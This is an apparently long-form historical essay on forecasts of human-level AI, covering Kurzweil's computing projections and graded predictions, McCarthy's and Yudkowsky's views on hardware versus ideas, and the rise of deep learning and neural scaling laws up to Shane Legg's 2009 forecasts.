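Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the fourth step, when people would multiply their intelligence by merging with machines. AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion times humanity's computing power, since machines equal to the whole human race look disruptive enough. Kurzweil's formula also doesn't reach a billion by 2045. It implies that $1,000 would buy about 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second that year and 10^26 only in 2049, so a year's production in 2045 would have about 24 million times humanity's computing power. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but writes of expanding our computing power by millions of times.

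### Yudkowsky's question about Moore's law

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap between human-level AI and the Singularity was absurd. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he recalls a talk, tentatively dated to 2004, where he asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same pace for decades after machines matched people. Faster chips would speed up the AIs, and AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people could spend thousands of subjective years designing chips. Kurzweil replied that faster research by AIs was what would keep Moore's law on track. The exchange probably took place in 2002, because Yudkowsky reported the same question and nearly the same answer from a recent conference in an email that June.

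Yudkowsky had already illustrated the idea in an early essay, which the blogger Laurel Papworth quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are AIs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into four years. In a 2001 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky called this a metaphor rather than a projection, and said it would apply only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed.

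Kurzweil's appendix covers this case. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square (dW/dt = W²), it becomes infinite at a definite date. The equation applies to Yudkowsky's AIs because faster chips both improve the product and speed up the people or machines improving it. Kurzweil set the equation aside because, he argued, finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge and the data fitted a double exponential. But a process can grow explosively for years before it reaches a physical limit, and all his data came from a period when people did the research.

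Kurzweil was right that engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so his curve already includes some help from machines. AI researchers might need more and more work for each doubling, and they would still have to wait for factories and experiments. These obstacles could slow Yudkowsky's sequence a great deal. But the old curve would continue only if they cancelled the growth in research effort almost exactly, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect that. His 2005 book also undercut his answer. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes a passage from it in which 1,000 scientists, each a thousand times smarter and faster than today's, experience one calendar year as a millennium.

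Yudkowsky was right that the trend depends on who does the research, but his predicted four-year collapse was no better supported than Kurzweil's steady curve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he later asked each side to state how much progress a given investment of thought returns, in a form that historical evidence could refute.

### What $1,000 bought in the 2020s

Kurzweil's own figures show that computing got cheaper more slowly than he forecast. In the 2024 book he calculates that, adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one every sixteen months. His 2005 formula implied a factor of about 220,000 over the same period, or one doubling a year.

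Whether $1,000 could buy as much computing power as a human brain by 2023 depends partly on what counts as a calculation. A 32-bit floating-point number (single or full precision) carries about seven significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Multiplying 8-bit numbers needs much less circuitry, so the same chip can do many more multiplications per second. Trained neural networks often run well on 8-bit numbers because each output sums many small contributions, so rounding errors matter little. Synapses are noisy too, so the 8-bit figure is probably the fairer comparison with a brain.

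The table uses Nvidia's peak ratings and launch prices for two graphics cards. The RTX 4090 is rated at 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second at full precision and launched at $1,599, which works out to 5.2 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's original figure of 2 × 10^16 is about 390 times higher.

| Card and precision | Operations per second | Price | Per $1,000 | Against 2 × 10^16 (1999 estimate) | Against 10^14 (2024 estimate) |
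|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (2020), 32-bit | 3.0 × 10^13 | $699 | 4.3 × 10^13 | 470 times too slow | 2.3 times too slow |
| RTX 4090 (2022), 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | $1,599 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 390 times too slow | 1.9 times too slow |
| RTX 4090 (2022), 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^14 | $1,599 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 48 times too slow | 4 times faster than needed |

These prices leave out the rest of the computer, and real programs rarely reach peak speed. If performance per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the $1,000 computer matching the brain that Kurzweil originally predicted would arrive around 2030 at low precision and 2034 at full precision, roughly seven to eleven years late. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, is harsher. It compares his forecast for 2019, a device costing about $6,000 that matches the brain, with an Apple desktop computer that managed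 11 trillion operations per second for over $10,000, and finds a roughly thousandfold shortfall. But $6,000 worth of RTX 3080s a year later would have fallen short by a factor of about 80.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was nearly perfect by his 2024 estimate of the brain's computing power. He had good reasons to lower his earlier estimate, but he did so after the forecast date had passed, so the close match is a weak test of his forecasting.

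### Grading the predictions

Few forecasters have published as many dated predictions as Kurzweil. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* he wrote that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes many predictions for 2009 and 2019, on subjects including computers, education and warfare.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized the most careful independent grading of the 2009 list. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) describes how he split the list into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Nine of the eighteen who signed up did the work. Each received the statements in random order and rated them true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, and together they made 531 ratings. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011,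 and told the volunteers not to penalize obvious predictions. He also told them to give no benefit of the doubt and to count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. A separate group on Youtopia, a site that awards points for volunteer work, chose which statements from the same list to rate.

For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, published in 2020, Armstrong invited volunteers to rate 105 statements from the later list on the same scale. Thirty-four people made 3,078 ratings, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the percentages.

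| Who graded | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's 86% accuracy figure combines 115 predictions he rated entirely correct and 12 he rated essentially correct. He rated three as wrong. He had earlier scored a shorter list of 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that others often repeat the 86% figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

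Kurzweil defends his near misses by saying that he made predictions for decades rather than exact years. He counted telephones that translate speech as a success because the apps appeared late in 2009. But Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years, so timing can't explain much of the gap between his grades and theirs, and the wording of the predictions explains more. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried iPods in their pockets or wore them as pins. He marked displays that project images onto the eye as correct because a few companies and army units had them. A reader in 1999 would probably have expected much more from both predictions.

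The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into separate statements. One commenter on Armstrong's results observed that if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, the volunteers record four failures where Kurzweil may count one. A forecaster can also gain easy points by predicting faster computers in several forms. Another commenter suggested that volunteers may not know about the latest products, while Kurzweil may think that technologies are more widespread than they are. Armstrong judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, and said that even 30% was much better than chance. The commenters rightly doubted that anyone could calculate a chance rate for such a mixed list.

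The predictions about virtual reality lowered the 2019 score the most. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, including phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and an artificial sense of touch that people would often prefer to the real thing. They gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist. Kurzweil's predictions about software did better than those about hardware and biology. He expected massively parallel neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which was far from obvious in 1999. But he also expected genetic algorithms to be used alongside them, and he thought the designs would come from brain scans, which have contributed little to the designs of today's language models.

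### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

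In Alan Turing's 1950 test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text, but he left the details open. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets detailed rules for a bet. A committee of three picks three human judges and three human competitors whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three competitors for two hours apiece, twenty-four hours in all. The candidates may invent life stories. The computer must fool at least two judges into calling it human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

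These rules are much tougher than those of the contests that have made headlines. In 2014 the organizers of one such contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, but Kurzweil did not accept the claim. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious announcements before a real pass.

The bet's deadline is still about three years away. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the bet's terms. On a related question, about a long and adversarial test with well-informed judges, their median date was April 2029. Kurzweil could win the bet without his full forecast for 2029 coming true, because a machine can imitate a person in conversation without being able to do everything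 that people do.

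## 1970s–2008: the case that AI was waiting for ideas, not hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil expected the software to be ready by the time the hardware was, but several founders of AI thought the hardware was already good enough and that nobody knew what to run on it. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, held this view for decades. Long after his 1976 exchange with Moravec, McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

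### The missing program

The argument starts from the belief that thinking is a kind of computation. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about the field, says McCarthy and his colleagues were convinced that computers could think, and perhaps know that they were thinking. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the brain a "meat machine". According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy* (2024), McCarthy thought that brains explicitly represent knowledge and reason about it, and he wanted computers to do the same.

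If thinking is computation, the case against waiting for better hardware is short:

1. Intelligence consists of procedures for reaching goals in the world.
2. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure, given enough memory and time.
3. A faster computer finishes sooner but gives the same answers.
4. In the 1970s nobody had a program that was intelligent even when it ran slowly. What was missing was therefore the program.

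Extra speed helps least when a program works by trying every possibility. A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about thirty. A computer that is a thousand times faster can look only two moves further, one for each side. A better algorithm can help much more. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard algorithm, skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, and at its best it lets the same computer look twice as far ahead.

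McCarthy turned this into a general rule. When a computer needs a lot of computation to match people at a task, he wrote, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. For this reason, he thought chess programs had become a distraction. A Russian colleague had called chess the fruit fly of AI, and McCarthy complained that researchers were behaving like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. Go, an East Asian board game, was an even clearer example. People divide a Go position into separate battles, analyse each one, and then consider how they affect each other, while programs looked at the whole board at once and played very badly.

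He was right that chess needed far less computation than Deep Blue had used. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. But programmers achieved this mainly through better pruning and scoring of positions, rather than by working out how grandmasters think. His rule also assumes that people use little computation. Kasparov consciously considered only a few moves, but choosing those moves unconsciously may have taken an enormous amount of computation.

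McCarthy's claim about the computers of the 1970s goes much further than his claim about chess. If Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain was right, a PDP-10 imitating one would take about three years to produce one second of thought. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the time, could do about 160 million arithmetic operations per second and would have needed a week. For a PDP-10 to keep pace with a person, its program would have had to use 100 million times less computation than the brain. McCarthy gave no estimate to support his claim about these computers. A PDP-10 also held only about a megabyte in memory, roughly the text of one long novel, so it would have had to fetch nearly all the information it used from much slower disks.

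The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. The other three show that speed can't fix a bad program, but, as Moravec had argued in 1976, speed can help people find a good one. A fast computer can also find one itself by learning from examples. McCarthy had considered learning, and thought that a machine that learns as a child does would work eventually, but that programs could learn only what their designs allowed them to represent, which in 2007 was very little. This was a fair criticism of the programs he knew, but it doesn't settle what a more flexible learner could do with a million times more computing power, which was the question Moravec cared about.

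Minsky also thought AI lacked theories, although he wasn't looking for one master algorithm. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of scientists' recollections, he said people have perhaps twenty or thirty strategies for learning and solving problems, and a higher level of management that chooses between them. He wanted more researchers to study how to combine such methods. He said programs that imitate evolution could solve some problems, but they didn't have the billions of years evolution took to produce the human brain.

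The founders of AI emphasized ideas but were still overconfident about dates. American Heritage (2001) quotes Minsky's 1967 claim that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Around the same time, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. According to Stanford, McCarthy lost a bet he made in 1968 with the chess master David Levy about how well computers would play chess ten years later. These forecasts failed because their makers thought they already had most of the necessary ideas, and projections of hardware growth could not have corrected that mistake.

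By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. By 1987 McCarthy would say only that human-level AI might be anywhere from 5 to 500 years away, and he pointed out that a hundred years had passed between Mendel's work on heredity and the discovery of the genetic code. In 2007 he wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict the date. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he suggested that even easy ideas might take a long time to find because people are bad at observing their own thinking. His example was Leibniz, who invented binary numbers but not the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole worked out 150 years later.

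### Yudkowsky's forecast for 2020

Yudkowsky began on the hardware side of this debate. At seventeen he announced his essay on accelerating computer speeds (Yudkowsky 1996, in *Sites*) and told readers the goal was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In a September 1998 mailing-list post, he treated the brain's computing power as a useful threshold. With that much power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. With substantially less power, it would probably take ten. He added that a good fraction of the existing internet would be enough, so humanity had passed "the point of no return in 1996".

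This forecast gave hardware a smaller role than Moravec did. A large cut in computing power only doubled the wait, because Yudkowsky assumed he could supply the missing knowledge himself. In the same discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Robin Hanson said Yudkowsky's analysis depended on a few big wins. Hanson thought that progress in AI pointed instead to many small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

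Whether AI needs many small ideas or a few great ones matters for predicting when AGI will arrive. If it needs thousands of small improvements, lucky and unlucky years tend to average out, and a forecaster can hope to measure the pace of progress and extend it. If it needs three or four great ideas, the last one might come next year or in fifty years. Someone who thinks ideas matter most can therefore still trust trend lines, provided the ideas are small and numerous.

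In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the "most realistic estimate" for a self-improving AI that surpasses humanity was 2020. He later quoted this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he grouped his teenage attempt with the failed forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he explained that the date assumed progress would continue at its current rate and no other revolutionary technology would arrive first, but he did not explain how he had reached it. He expected molecular nanotechnology by about 2010 and feared that a war fought with it would destroy the world. He therefore wanted to finish the AI between 2005 and 2010, and hoped to do so by having volunteers build its core as free software.

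In the plan, Yudkowsky gave a single year for the arrival of AI, the technology that mattered most to him. In 2021 he excused this on the grounds that almost nobody used ranges of probabilities in 1999. But the plan used one for nanotechnology, giving it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint. Elsewhere he wrote that people should express beliefs as "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", so he knew how to state his uncertainty.

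The plan also shows that he moved gradually from believing in hardware to believing in ideas. He already rejected the view that a mind is "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and he complained that earlier researchers had chosen simple theories because their computers were small. He quoted McCarthy's remark that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. But he still thought brute force was worth trying. If nanotechnology came first and produced vastly faster computers, a crude AI might search widely enough to make up for its stupidity. He thought this plausible because evolution had succeeded in producing people.

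Several things seem to have moved him away from predicting dates and relying on brute-force computing. After helping found the Singularity Institute in 2000, he added a note to the plan saying a better understanding of self-improving AI might cut the resources it needed. He also read research on how people misjudge probabilities, and in 2006 he circulated a draft on how such errors distort thinking about global risks. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

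The biggest change concerned safety. In autobiographical blog posts from autumn 2008, he wrote that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He came to believe that it would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, so its builders had to know exactly what they were making. This is a good reason to want understanding before anyone builds AGI, but it isn't evidence that people can't build AGI without it. His later writing often makes both claims side by side.

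### Can a mind run on less computation than a brain?

By 2021 Yudkowsky was confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind as powerful as a human one using fewer operations per second than the brain uses. If he was right, the brain would be a less reliable guide to when AGI will arrive, because AGI could require less computing power than any estimate based on biology. He gave three reasons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec.

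He started with the speed of neurons, most of which can fire no more than about 200 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain recognizes a face or a word in at most 100 sequential steps. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A processor that runs three billion steps a second can do about 15 million times as many sequential steps in the same time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the parallel jobs in turn, but a parallel machine can't always imitate a serial one, because some steps need the result of the step before.

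Looking up a name in an alphabetical list of a million shows how much this can save. A machine that takes one step at a time can check the middle name, discard half the list, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine that has to make all its comparisons at once needs about a million, and one that can make them in two rounds needs about 2,000.

The example also shows the limits of the argument. The brain isn't restricted to one or two rounds, and in 100 steps it could do this search with as few operations as any computer. Many mental tasks also gain little from long chains of steps. Each patch of an image needs its own processing, and a fast serial chip has to do all that work too. Chips have also become only slightly faster at sequential work since the mid-2000s, because higher speeds made them too hot, and nearly all the later growth in computing power has come from doing more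 operations in parallel. Yudkowsky's argument does prove that a serial machine never needs more operations than a parallel one for the same job. It makes savings likely for careful reasoning, where each thought depends on the last, but it doesn't estimate the savings for the whole mind.

His second reason was that exact machines can imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse. Synapses are unreliable, so a brain needs a great many of them to do exact arithmetic. A person might take ten seconds to add 16,986 and 11,398. By Moravec's estimate, the brain could do 10^15 operations in that time, while a chip needs only one operation to find the sum. An artificial mind could use exact arithmetic and perfect memory whenever they helped, but precision is wasted on much of what brains do, because that work tolerates noise well. A digital circuit needs roughly a couple of thousand transistors to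 multiply two 8-bit numbers, which is about the job that a single synapse does imprecisely. Exact machines therefore save the most computation on tasks that people are bad at, while forecasters who use the brain as a benchmark are usually thinking of tasks that people are good at.

Yudkowsky's third reason was that evolution optimizes poorly, especially for traits that evolved recently. ATP synthase, the molecule that makes cells' fuel, wastes almost no energy, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. A neuron, by contrast, has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can fire again, and he estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. Since neurons are far older than human intelligence, he expected the software of general intelligence to be even further from optimal.

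Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Dividing that by Yudkowsky's half a million gives about 10^16, close to the higher estimates of the brain's operations per second. His figure is therefore reasonable, but it measures energy per operation, and his conclusion is about the number of operations a mind needs. A device can waste electricity while it runs an excellent program. Computers use more energy per operation than brains anyway. Nvidia's RTX 4090, at 450 watts, uses about 27 times as much per full-precision operation as a 20-watt brain doing 10^14 operations a second, and about three times as much at 8-bit precision.

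People who think the brain is efficient have a good reply, which Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, made most fully in a long 2022 essay. He argued that the theoretical minimum is the wrong comparison, because a reliable signal takes much more energy than the minimum and most of the energy in any computer goes into moving information along wires. An engineer who had to fit the brain's connections and memory into a skull and power them with 20 watts would also choose slow, noisy parts and run them in parallel. The features Yudkowsky lists as handicaps would then be sensible ways to limit heat.

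But this defends the brain's hardware, and Yudkowsky mainly criticized its software. The best evidence for the software is how little experience it needs. A child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions of words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and parts of words. Evolution may have found learning methods that engineers have not yet matched, but those methods aren't necessarily the best possible. Human brains also have to fit through the birth canal, grow from a modest number of genes and use much of their capacity to run a body. Given these constraints, Yudkowsky is probably right that a more efficient design for general intelligence exists.

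He was less confident about the first AGI. In the same dialogue he allowed that its builders might use less hardware than a brain or more, and that biologists could still discover an overlooked process inside neurons that takes a lot of computation. An ideal design affects a forecast only if people find it early, and the first people to build AGI may understand it badly and compensate with more computing power. A compute forecaster could therefore accept all three of his reasons and still expect the first AGI to need more computation than a brain.

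### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky applied his demand for understanding to neural networks in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he complained that people kept asking whether he built neural networks or expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules. ("Connectionist" is an older word for work on neural networks.) He thought this was a false choice, because many AI methods belonged to neither camp, and he attributed its popularity to good marketing.

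In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky criticized the hope that neural networks would think because they were like the brain. He argued that the usual network of the time resembled a brain only on the surface. Both look like webs of simple units, but he saw no reason to think that the web was what mattered. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he described a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky told him that people's ignorance of how a program works can't be what makes it work. The man then proposed copying a brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky compared this to building a flying machine when all you know about flight is that birds somehow manage it. He added that even if the copying succeeded, nobody could predict that the result would be safe.

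These posts make a good case that a network won't be intelligent just because it looks like a brain, and that a method isn't powerful just because nobody understands it. They don't show that a large network trained with enough computation would fail. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 1999 when he recommended brute force as a fallback. The comparison with flight doesn't settle the question either, since Moravec had used the same history to argue the opposite.

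The posts also gave no size or date at which neural networks would stop improving, so nobody can mark them as a failed forecast. But a reader who took them seriously in 2008 would probably have looked elsewhere for progress in AI. The safety warning doesn't depend on whether neural networks work, and it applies with more force if they do, because the builders then have a powerful machine they can't explain.

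During the same weeks, Yudkowsky was debating Hanson on the blog, and their disagreement had hardly changed since 1998. Hanson expected AI to need a lot of specialized work in each field of knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought a general design could do without most of it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he should have stressed that his claims were only lower bounds on what general methods could do, because the game-playing and language systems of the following decade surprised even him.

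## 2009–2020: neural networks scale, and who had expected it

In 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote posts doubting that neural networks would think just because they looked like brains, researchers had no dependable way to turn a much faster computer into a much better learning program. By 2020 they had one, and OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, could estimate in advance how much a language model would improve with ten times the computation.

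### What extra models bought in 2007

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky uses a Netflix contest to show what machine learning was like just before deep learning took over. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. It published a large set of past ratings for contestants to learn from and kept others hidden for scoring.

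The BellKor team won the 2007 progress prize with a weighted average of 107 separate models. *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), a blog post about the team's paper, lists them by type, including 30 matrix factorizations, 18 models that predicted ratings from similar cases, and 16 restricted Boltzmann machines, which are small neural networks with two layers of units. Matrix factorizations describe each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predict a rating from how well the lists match. According to Yudkowsky, the team didn't train one larger model instead because in 2007 nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting far more computation into a method.

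The team's scores support him. The typical error of all 107 models together was 0.8712 stars, 8.43% better than Cinematch, according to the announcement in KDnuggets (2007), a newsletter on data mining. A blend of three models had an error of 0.8793 stars, about 7.6% better than Cinematch, and eleven models were enough for an 8% improvement. Going from three models to 107 therefore cut the error by less than 1%.

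BellKor said it had included all 107 models mainly for convenience, because it had accumulated them over the year, and that far fewer were necessary. It advised other contestants to look for substantially different approaches instead of refining one. *Who rated what*, an ERCIM News article by the winners of another 2007 contest on Netflix data, reported that very different methods picked up similar patterns, which made predictions hard to improve beyond a certain point. People working on these problems in 2007 had good reason to think that progress would come from new ideas.

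### Why deep networks would not train

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The calculation starts at the output and moves back through the network, multiplying an error signal by a new factor at each layer. Researchers usually gave their units an S-shaped response with a slope of at most one quarter. Unless large parameters compensate, ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing. If the parameters are too large, the signal grows out of control.

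In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way around this. They trained one layer at a time as a restricted Boltzmann machine, stacked the layers, and used the result as the starting point for gradient descent. Yudkowsky says the method set off the deep-learning revolution but still failed with about a dozen layers.

He overstates how badly deep networks worked before then. Yann LeCun had been training networks with several layers since the late 1980s, and banks used them to read cheques. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and two colleagues set a record for recognizing handwritten digits using an ordinary network with five hidden layers. They used gradient descent in its 1980s form, without Hinton's layer-by-layer training, and credited their result to many altered copies of the training images and the speed of graphics cards. Earlier researchers had been held back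 at least partly by a lack of computing power, which supports Moravec's 1976 argument that researchers with faster machines would discover which methods work.

### Image recognition and Go

A result in 2012 persuaded most of the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters in ImageNet, a yearly contest to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. They replaced the S-shaped response with one whose slope stays at 1 for positive inputs, so the signal shrinks much less on its way back. They trained the network on 1.2 million images for five or six days, using two video-game graphics cards. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. They wrote that their results would improve if people simply waited for faster graphics chips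 and bigger datasets.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. McCarthy had used Go as his example of a game that programs would play badly until someone worked out how people divide the board into separate battles. Without working this out, DeepMind's engineers trained one network on 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves, improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another to judge who was winning. AlphaGo also searched ahead, but examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. McCarthy was right that a good player doesn't need to search so many positions, but the knowledge that made this possible came from training.

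AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules and games against itself, without human games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games, and within 24 hours AlphaZero had beaten a leading program at each. DeepMind could now use the same method for all three games and improve play directly by adding computation.

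### What ten times the computation buys

Language processing followed a similar path. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage at once and therefore suits chips that do many operations in parallel. OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word of ordinary web text. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fairly coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, in May 2020, had a very similar design and 175 billion parameters.

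Between the two, OpenAI published a formula for the gains. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss. The loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. If it always gave the right answer a probability p, the loss would be −ln p. They found that the loss follows a power law:

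L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so ten times the computation makes the loss 11% smaller. The formula gives these values near the scale of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP:

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right next word or word-piece |
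|---|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.88 | 15% |
| 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.68 | 19% |
| 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.49 | 22% |

These gains are small, since halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. But people could now plan around them, because the results followed the formula over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening at the largest scales. In the Netflix contest, using 36 times as many models cut the error by under 1%, whereas under the formula 36 times the compute would cut the loss by 16%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since human ratings contain a lot of noise that no method can predict, but the difference in returns is large.

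The size of a network also mattered far more than its proportions. With the number of parameters fixed, the ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold and change the loss only slightly. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The basic design did matter, though. The LSTM, an older type of network, matched transformers on the first words of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where it had to use more context.

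The formula implies that the loss falls towards zero, which cannot happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues said the trend must flatten at some point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds a minimum loss to the equation and treats the law as an empirical fit to a particular range, because different conditions give different slopes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes theorists as still working out why the power law appears. One popular suggestion is that the data already contain power laws, such as the regular way word frequencies fall off from common words to rare ones. The 2020 advice was to put most extra compute into bigger models and only a little into more text, but in 2022 DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate.

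The main problem in forecasting when AGI will arrive is that nobody knows which loss corresponds to human-level ability. The loss falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the full model almost never got them wrong and solved about 80% of three-digit sums. The formula predicted how much the loss would fall, but not the improvement in arithmetic. Researchers had learned how computation improves predictions, but to estimate R(K), the hardware that AGI requires, they still needed to know how good the predictions have to be.

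### Shane Legg's forecasts, 2009 to 2011

Some people had expected a result like this, but the dates of their statements matter, because it was much easier to believe in scale in May 2020 than in 2009. In December 2009, Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher whose doctoral thesis was on machine superintelligence, wrote in the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he wrote out his probabilities more carefully, his most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028 because of the weight he gave to the 2030s, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He did not define "human-level", though he predicted that sceptics would deny it had been reached when it was.

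Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, and concluded that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle any more. He thought the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help them search and let them succeed with less efficient algorithms. This combines McCarthy's view that the program was missing with Moravec's view of how people would find it.

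He had two reasons to expect the algorithms soon. Experts in the neuroscience unit where he worked, at University College London, told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward and would understand it within ten years. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, and doubted that neuroscience would help with it for at least five years, but he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten. He named several candidates, beginning with deep belief networks, which are stacks of Hinton's restricted Boltzmann machines. He had also read that graphics cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

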